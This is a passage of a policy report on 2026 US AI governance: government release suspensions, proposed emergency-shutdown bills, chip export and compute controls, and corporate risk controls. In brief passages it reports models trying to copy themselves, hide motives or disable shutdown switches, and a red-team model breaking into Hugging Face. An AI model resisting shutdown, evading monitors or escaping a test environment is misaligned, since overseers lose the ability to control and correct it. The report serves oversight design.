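A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Critics have mostly accepted Lutnick's account. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and ARI writes that the administration is regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria.

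The two cases differ legally. If Just Security is right about the legal basis, the June letter created a licence requirement in the strict sense, for access by foreigners. OpenAI received only a request, and no law would have stopped it from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose its two best models on the authority of the same official who reportedly phoned OpenAI.

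OpenAI waited much as a licence applicant would, but with fewer rights. An applicant can read the standard, receives a decision, and can challenge a refusal in court, whereas a company that has agreed to wait has no decision to challenge. Anthropic did receive a formal order, but it complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided its evidence only verbally.

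When the government keeps its reasons secret, it is also hard to rule out bad ones. Just Security notes that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and that some people suspected the government of singling the company out. The Commerce Department could have answered this suspicion by publishing its grounds. Just Security adds that without wider safety rules, the department may have no tool except private letters of this kind.

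On the day of the order, Anthropic said it supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI has also asked for a repeatable process. Both companies would gain from predictable rules, so their proposals deserve careful reading, but the public has much the same interest here. The disagreement is mostly about how officials should use the power and who should check them.

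### Three designs for an emergency order

Three American proposals would give officials a legal power to stop a model. In ARI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act, which went to the U.S. House of Representatives in July, that power is a backstop to wider rules on developers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is almost entirely about the power itself.

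| | ARI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Senior officials in offices that the law names | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Condition | Severe harm, present or imminent | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened, outside testing |
| What officials can stop | Development, internal use and release | Development, internal use and release | Probably only models on offer to outside customers |
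| Route to court | The government must ask a court for an extension within 72 hours | The company can sue once there is a final order, up to 45 days later | The company has 60 days to petition an appeals court |
| How long an order lasts | Until a court rules or a fixed period runs out | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit in the text |
| Largest civil penalty for disobeying | Not specified | $10m per violation per day | $20m per day |

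ARI would put the burden on the government. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless officials petitioned a court, which could uphold it only on substantial evidence of severe harm. Had this been the law in June, the Commerce Department would have had to go to court by the late afternoon of Monday 15 June with stronger evidence than a verbal account. But three days, two of them a weekend, is very little time to prepare technical evidence about a new kind of attack. A judge might allow a dangerous model to return because the government's testers had not finished.

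The blueprint contains a second way to stop a model, which could matter more. Each developer's safety framework would have to state the conditions for stopping development or release, and work would halt during any dispute about whether a safeguard was adequate, until somebody resolved it. ARI mentions no 72-hour limit here, so depending on who can raise a dispute, the halt could last much longer than an emergency order.

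The FRONTIER Act would work in stages:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
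3. After that, or if the company never asks for a hearing, the secretary can issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and renewing it takes fresh findings.
4. The company can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

No court could review the provisional order before stage four, except on constitutional claims. The official who issued the order would also decide the hearing or choose the officer who conducts it. An 18-day suspension like Anthropic's could therefore begin and end without a judge reviewing it. The public might not see it either, because only final orders have to be published. Still, the company would receive a written basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and congressional committees would get a copy within three days. Anthropic says the letter it received gave no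 details of the concern.

The bill also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Where the risk is that a model will help someone build a cyber weapon, the help must be of a kind that is not publicly available. Anthropic's evidence about weaker models would have been directly relevant to that condition, and the Commerce Department might well have lost the argument. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the bill, considers it a strength that the department would step in only at this level of danger.

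Another clause would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause seems to be aimed at episodes like June's, but read literally, it covers only restrictions based on such a risk. An official with a weaker case could cite a lesser security concern, avoid the bill's hearings and deadlines, and send another private export letter. Congress could close this gap by making the procedure the only way to impose any security restriction on the release of a frontier model, though the procedure would then need a lower threshold for lesser dangers.

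An order would also cover fine-tuned and merged versions of the model, and later models that learned in substantial part from its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by renaming a slightly changed copy. It would also bind a cloud provider that knew of the order and kept running the model with the developer.

### A duty to be able to switch a model off

The Kill Switch Act would require companies to build in, in advance, the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The regulator would also consider requiring intermediate steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Act would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of compute to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering them.

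The intermediate steps are the most useful idea in the bill. If officials could only allow a model or shut it down, they would hesitate to shut it down, for the same reason that they would hesitate to revoke a major developer's charter. Anthropic's new filter, which sends a blocked request to an older model and leaves everything else alone, is a small working example of an intermediate step.

The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's text lets the secretary issue an order only after a "covered incident" has occurred. Ten deaths or $100 million of damage would count if the model's conduct was unintended. It would also count if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid something from a monitor, or pursued a goal that neither its developer nor its operator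 intended, even if nobody was hurt.

The last condition is very broad, since a coding agent that ignores its instructions arguably meets it. But a bypass like Amazon's, in which a person gets the model to do something its safeguards should block, would probably not count until it had caused enormous damage. This bill would have provided no basis for the order that took Fable 5 offline.

The switch might also fail for technical reasons when needed. Semafor points out that capable models know they might be switched off, and that developers have caught models trying to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch. The bill requires an audit after a shutdown order to confirm that the company obeyed, but it does not mention practice shutdowns. Requiring companies to switch off a running model each year while inspectors watched would reveal a faulty switch before it was needed.

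### Models that stay inside the company

A check on release covers only models that a developer plans to release. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June. The next day, OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in continue despite an alert. Government testers were examining GPT-5.6 at the time, but the danger came mainly from a model that OpenAI never intended to sell. Under the executive order, the government gets access to a model before the developer shares it with trusted partners, and this model would never have reached that stage.

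Press reports, including DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), linked the Kill Switch Act to this incident. The two representatives introduced it on 23 July, the week OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, but the draft is dated 13 July. Its definition of an incident excludes red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) and other structured testing, which is what OpenAI was doing. An official could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that this environment was no longer controlled. Even so, the bill identifies companies by the models they offer to outsiders, so it probably doesn't cover a model that nobody outside the company could use.

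ARI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act would both let officials stop development and internal use, but officials could use these powers only if they knew about the danger. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and the independent verifiers that the largest developers must hire would have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. This channel is sensible, but it depends on the company recognising the danger. The on-call staff at OpenAI who saw the alert on 27 June decided that the test did not need to stop, so they would probably not have reported it to Washington.

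The June order did apply inside Anthropic, where it cut off foreign employees but, by Anthropic's account, let Americans keep using the models. Restricting internal access by nationality might make sense as a guard against espionage, but it does nothing about a model that misbehaves regardless of who is using it.

Restricting a model's release barely affects training either. Anthropic could keep training new models while Fable 5 was offline, and it released its next two in September. A long delay would eventually slow a developer by cutting the revenue that pays for its chips, but 13 or 18 days is too short for that. Longer delays could also make oversight harder, because a company that wants AI to do its research can keep using a model it is not allowed to sell, while far fewer outsiders would be able to discover what the model can do.

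Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model, so an order after release would come too late. Review before release therefore matters more for open models than for any others. Yet Stan reports that the White House mostly left out open-model developers.

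## Controls on chips and computing power

Nobody can recall the copies of a published model, but somebody had to make, sell, house and power the chips that trained it. Compute governance uses those chips as a point of control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made an influential case for it. They compared compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled staff) and argued that compute is the easiest to govern, for four reasons:

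- Officials can detect it, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.
- Suppliers can withhold it, because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it.
- Officials can count it, because every type of chip has a known speed.
- Few firms make it. TSMC produces most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

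Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold than chips, because anyone who has a copy can make another. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

Sastry and colleagues say a government can use computing power to see who is training what, to steer which developers get chips, and to enforce limits on dangerous work. Seeing who is training what requires records, steering chips requires control over sales, and enforcing limits requires someone who can cut off a user who already has access. The group did not agree on which measures would be desirable, but recommended exempting small-scale computing.

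Records of computing use could reveal some things that model tests miss. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so no test before release would have covered it. But OpenAI rents most of its chips, so its cloud providers would have had records of heavy use, though not of what the model was learning to do.

### The chips that one training run needs

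To see how many chips it takes to reach the state laws' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, suppose each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 at a precision developers often use for training. Suppose also that each chip does useful work 40 per cent of the time, since chips spend much of a run waiting for data and for one another.

1. In a day, the chip performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.5×10^19 operations.
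2. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days.
3. A developer that wants to finish in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips.

At 60 per cent useful work the estimate falls to about 21,000 chips, and at 30 per cent it rises to about 43,000. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 32,000 of them need about 22 megawatts before cooling. A power company will notice a customer of that size, but may not know what the customer is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a computer scientist's survey of 20 possible controls, points out that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. Nobody has published how often a check based on electricity use would raise a false alarm.

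A single training run is also hard to notice in a large fleet of chips. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could complete about 54 runs of this size in 90 days if they did nothing else, so one run would use less than 2 per cent of them over that period. An official could work out from a chip count how much OpenAI was able to train, but would need records of how the chips were used to find out what it was training.

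### Export licences

Governments already use export controls more than any other control on AI hardware. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system, which works roughly as follows:

1. BIS sets a performance level above which a chip needs a licence. It measures "total processing performance" (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 16,000.
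2. A seller must apply before it ships such a chip to China, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.
3. BIS either starts from a presumption of denial or considers each case on its merits.
4. BIS can also put a company on its Entity List. Sellers then need a licence for controlled American goods, and will usually not get one.

The controls also cover advanced chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because they extend to foreign products that depend on American technology.

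Export licensing rules for chips depend on who the buyer is and where its parent company is based. A Chinese developer needs a licence to import chips, while an American developer can buy them at home without one, regardless of how careful either is.

American policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains, would have required licences worldwide and set allocations for many countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip, and in January 2026 BIS moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review.

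According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), applicants must show that the exports will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number that go to American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

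By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese buyers, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). If each performed like the chip in the calculation above, together they could complete about 27 runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Their combined compute would be about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The 150,000 chips approved for Tencent could complete four such runs at once.

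Very few of these chips seem to have arrived. Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped as of May. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. Nvidia told The Straits Times that by November it had stopped shipping H200s to China (*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). The 27 runs therefore measure what the government was willing to allow, and China's actual gain has been much smaller.

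In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), former US official Chris McGuire called the approvals "astonishing" and noted that more than 30 per cent of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

### Renting chips in another country

Companies that cannot buy advanced AI chips may still be able to rent access to them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as the United States tightened its controls on sales to China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres that sold computing time to Chinese companies. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity was a service its rules did not cover, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI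 Chips* (2026).

One remedy is a know-your-customer rule, which requires cloud providers to identify their customers and report some of them, much as banks do. Providers' billing records already contain much of the information they would need, including the type of chips each customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. A provider could add up a customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

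Software can also estimate what a customer is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who are trying to disguise their work. A customer could also split a training run between several providers. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took about 5.8×10^23 FLOP to train, and its developers could in theory have presented that as 58 unrelated jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Providers would have to share records to detect this.

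Cloud records would also cover some developers better than others. Outside firms have records of what OpenAI and Anthropic use, because both rent their chips. For Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, a know-your-customer rule would mostly have a parent company reporting on its own subsidiary, so a regulator would need inspections or audits to check the figures.

A BIS rule released on 16 November 2026 brought customer checks to foreign data centres when it took effect three days later. A supplier needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

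*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. On the assumptions above, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule adds together linked data centres that share workloads, so a Chinese developer that rented 750 chips from each of 43 data centres to reach 32,000 would probably exceed the threshold if it used them all for a single training run.

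The supplier must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, the rule treats the supplier as knowing about a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator also needs a licence if, after the sale, it starts renting the chips to a restricted company above the threshold. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

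The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned companies are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month.

The rule may face a challenge in court. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill, but BIS issued the rule before the bill became law. BIS also maintains that a rule from October 2023 already prohibited the practice, which would surprise many data centres that had relied on its advice.

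The rule's main limitation for safety oversight is that it is based on who owns the customer, so a supplier could comply fully without learning what anyone was training. The rule also does nothing to monitor American developers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report large training runs and cloud providers to report very large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

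### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. If we assume that each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, that money would have bought about 115,000 chips, enough for three simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

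US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month. The department added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months later, on 23 November 2026, and Congress is now looking into the delay. During those months Nvidia's list bound only Nvidia, whereas an Entity List entry would have restricted every seller of controlled American goods.

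The department listed six other companies on the same day, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a report that Apex had lent money to Megaspeed, whose Malaysian subsidiary pledged its entire business as collateral. Alibaba said the listing was a mistake and denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips. Investigators could check for such a link in loan documents and company filings, without examining any AI model.

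Lawyers and former officials also disagree about what the listing covers. McGuire noticed that it lacked "Footnote 4", a provision that extends a listing to foreign-made goods containing American technology. He thought the listing would have almost no effect, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. The listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS also rejects McGuire's reading. Any gap therefore probably concerns less powerful chips.

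### Checking where a chip is

Customs papers record where a chip was supposed to go. A location check tests where it is now, using the time that a signal takes to travel:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message.
2. The chip signs the message with a secret key that no other chip has, and returns it.
3. The server measures how long the exchange took.

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If a server sends a message to a chip and receives the reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server there.

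A quick answer proves that a chip is close, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. The method also depends on the key staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could answer from a computer near the server. Location checks help against smuggling, but a customer in Shenzhen could still use a chip in Singapore remotely, and catching that requires checking customers.

Location checks should be cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. By December 2025 Nvidia had built an optional version that measures the delay in reaching its own servers, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. American calls for such checks had already led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about backdoors in its chips, which Nvidia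 strongly denied existed.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI compute) outside the United States. The tool already covered more than 100,000 processors, and its results are meant for Commerce Department audits, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has not disclosed what happens to a provider that fails to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The Commerce Department audits will be important because Nvidia earns money from the customers it is checking.

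### Limits built into the hardware

Export licences apply when a chip is sold or moved. To enforce a limit on chips that a customer already owns, a government would need some control inside the chip or over the building where it runs. Ansari sorts the possible controls by how ready they are:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Available now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
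| Near term | Know-your-customer rules, location checks by software, a registry of chips |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counting of operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve, limits on the links between chips |

The controls that an international treaty would need most are among the least ready for use. Without a reliable way to count computing operations, for example, a country could not prove that it had kept to a limit on training.

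The H100 chip has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. An alternative is to put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure beside the chip, where it would monitor everything that goes in and out and destroy its secret keys if somebody broke the seal. This concentrates the protection in one place but creates a single point of failure.

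Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and a regulator renews it by sending a signed licence. If the allowance runs out, the block stops the part of the chip it controls, and the chip no longer works properly. A block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once engineers add protection against attacks that read a key from fluctuations in power use.

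The protection a chip needs depends on the attacker. A company avoiding a fee will mostly look for flaws in the software, while a well-funded smuggler could attack the chip itself. A government with a specialised laboratory can open almost any chip, but doing this to thousands would be extremely expensive. Ansari therefore suggests aiming to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, which inspectors could find as nuclear inspectors do. A government could do more damage by planting a weakness in the design or at the factory, because every chip from that production line would then contain it.

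*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise calls for more research into adapting existing chip components and protecting them from tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them. A project started now would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips already in data centres would not have the new controls.

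A working off-switch would also let whoever controlled it disable another country's data centres. The June order against Anthropic's models took two products offline, whereas an expired chip licence could stop every model running on the hardware. Some researchers would require several governments to agree before a chip shut down, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

### The bills in the defence package

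Congress may soon write some of these controls into law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes three bills that the Senate included in its version of the annual defence authorisation:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would act against smuggling, with security mechanisms for exported chips.
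- The MATCH Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip export licences, which Congress could block by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). But a joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority to override a veto, so Congress could rarely stop a sale that the president wanted. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would permanently bar China from buying or renting the most advanced chips.

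Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last committee chairman who had to approve the bills did so on 3 December. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed such a package every year for half a century.

The chip industry's trade association has called the mechanisms in these bills "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This criticism is fair for tamper-resistant hardware but less convincing for software location checks, since Nvidia's tool already covers more than 100,000 processors.

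A former congressman makes a broader objection in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. He expects the same to happen with chips, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

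The precedent is worth taking seriously, but it is still uncertain how much the controls accelerated Huawei's growth. China was already seeking independence from foreign chips and restricts foreign firms' access to its market, so Huawei would probably have grown under looser controls too. The Huawei figures also count accelerators, which is a poor measure of their performance.

### What the objections weaken

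Critics raise several other objections to compute governance, and few of them affect all three uses equally.

| Objection | Seeing who trains what | Steering who gets chips | Enforcing limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given ability gets cheaper | Fixed thresholds miss more models; the largest runs stay visible | Buys less time | Fixed caps go out of date |
| Inference and small models | Misses small users | Still limits how many copies anybody can run | Works mainly on hosted services |
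| Copying a stronger model's outputs | Catches the original run but may miss the copy | Weak, because copying takes fewer chips | Depends on the developer's control of its accounts |
| Open weights | Catches the original run only | Still limits large-scale use | Fails on private machines |
| Smuggling | Leaves chips that nobody has recorded | Raises the price and limits the scale | Defeats cloud controls; built-in limits would travel with the chip |

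Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of using a finished model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the cost of running models has fallen most steeply and that training has not become cheaper at the same pace.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability also fell 13-fold a year. A model that takes 32,000 chips for 90 days now would take about 2,500 next year and 190 the year after. After about 18 months, a Chinese developer could train it on 750 rented chips, the limit in the November rule. If the compute fell only threefold a year, that would become possible after nearly three and a half years. Steering chips therefore delays the spread of an ability, and the value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. The newest abilities will probably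 still appear first in very large runs, as long as developers use the compute they save for bigger runs, so being able to see those runs remains useful.

Inference causes a different problem, because the current thresholds count only training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 controls on the use of finished models and finds that the technology needed for 15 of them is already in commercial products. This assumes that the company running the model cooperates. None of the 20 would be adequate against a hostile state that ran the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards inside a model, although controls on the platform that hosts it can survive. Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second rater checked seven, agreed on five and was slightly stricter on the other two.

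Know-your-customer checks are also harder at this stage. A training customer is usually a large company with a long contract, while inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software. One person running one copy of a model will rarely stand out. But running 100,000 copies takes a great many chips, so control over who gets chips remains more effective here than the other two uses.

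Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. A company could train a "teacher" above a legal threshold, never release it, and sell a smaller copy that falls below the threshold. Compute records would still show the teacher's training run, but they are much less likely to show that an outsider has copied a model through its public service. On the assumptions above, 750 chips provide about 2.3×10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which could be plenty for a small copy. The copied model's developer is in the best position to notice the copying, because it can see when an account sends an unusual number of requests.

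Someone copying a model with open weights does not even need an account. Gomes describes free tools that run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud provider can monitor them, and argues that restricting access to models may push people towards such unsupervised use. Gomes proposes building checks into chips instead. This could eventually help with large users, but it would not affect machines people already own. It would also conflict with Sastry and colleagues' recommendation to leave small-scale computing alone.

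Smuggling has so far mattered more for small projects than for frontier training, at least in the cases that prosecutors have proved or described in detail. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $40,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips, which would take roughly two years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. They could still serve many users or train smaller models. Megaspeed's imports were nearly 30 times as large by value. If investigators prove that much of that hardware went to China, this estimate of smuggling is far too low.

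Developers may also learn to train without a large cluster. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, on computers spread across continents. In one run, the machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which makes the network traffic hard to recognise. These models are far from the frontier, and it is unclear whether the method can produce frontier models. If it can, inspectors could no longer assume that a dangerous run needs one large building, and limits on the links between chips would lose most of their effect.

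All three uses depend on chips coming from few suppliers. American rules have little effect on a chip that a Chinese company designs, makes and sells in China. Ansari cites one assessment that China is "years if not decades" from independence in chipmaking, and another that its newest designs are approaching recent Western ones. If independence takes 15 years, limits built into hardware could cover much of the world's compute for several years after they become common. If it takes five, those limits would arrive too late to affect Chinese developers, and governments would have to rely on licences, customer checks and location checks while supply remains concentrated.

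## Safety controls inside the company

An official could learn from records of chip use that a developer had trained a very large model, but not what its staff did when the model misbehaved. Their response depends on internal controls, the procedures, teams and reporting lines by which a company checks its own conduct. OpenAI's controls produced warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, but the people who could have stopped the test did not understand them.

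### Three lines and a board

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how an AI company could apply the scheme:

- Research and product teams (the first line) build the models and answer for the risks. A research lead is responsible for one project, and the executive in charge of research or products is responsible for all of them.
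- Risk, legal and compliance staff (the second line) advise those teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions. A chief risk officer usually leads them.
- Internal audit (the third line) checks whether everybody else's risk management works. It stays independent of management and reports directly to the board.

The board of directors oversees the executives and hears from all the teams responsible for safety controls. Its outside members work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them. Internal audit gives them a second source of information.

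The scheme spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–08. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75 per cent said their organisations followed it. Schuett found no public sign in 2022 that the big technology companies, or developers such as OpenAI and DeepMind, had adopted it. The big companies had internal auditors, but these often neglected AI's risks to society.

### Who can stop a release

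Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday, and on the Friday before, a tester finds a prompt that gets the model to give detailed help with a dangerous pathogen. The people who might step in have very different powers.

| Who | Power over Monday's release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research or product executive | Can postpone it | Gains from releasing on time |
| Risk, legal and compliance staff | Can object, and take the objection to the chief executive and the board's risk committee | Know only what the product team shows them |
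| Internal audit | None, since it reviews past decisions and reports to the board | Comes too late for this model |
| Chief executive | Can postpone it, or go ahead despite an objection | Answers for revenue as well as safety |
| Board | Can overrule or replace the chief executive | Meets rarely and relies on other people's reports |

The tester is not in the table because they can only pass the finding on. If the product team does not share it, the risk staff have nothing to object to.

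In Schuett's version, the risk staff can't stop the release themselves, and legal staff with the power to decide count as part of the first line. A company could still give its chief risk officer a veto, but product managers might then take more chances and trust the risk officer to catch the bad ones. Critics of the scheme already complain that sharing responsibility among several people leaves nobody responsible. Without a veto, however, a last-minute warning is easy to overrule, and a few days' delay does little harm compared with releasing a dangerous model. If only the chief executive could override the veto, and only in writing, there would at least be a record of the decision.

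Schuett also lists weaknesses that critics have found in banks. Banks have often rewarded risk-takers more for profits than for caution. Risk staff have not been independent enough of the risk-takers, and have often lacked the expertise to challenge them. The lack of expertise may be a worse problem in AI, because the people best able to question a frontier researcher's judgement are usually other frontier researchers, whom the company would rather have building models.

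### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 resembles Schuett's scheme. President Trump signed it alongside the heads of Nvidia, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. As The Tribune reports, each company promised four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
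2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the control teams and the auditors, and makes sure that somebody fixes what they find.

Because the controls apply during training, they should cover models a company never releases, including the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The accord is vaguer than Schuett about the internal team and doesn't separate risk staff from internal audit, so the same people could help design a control and then judge whether it works.

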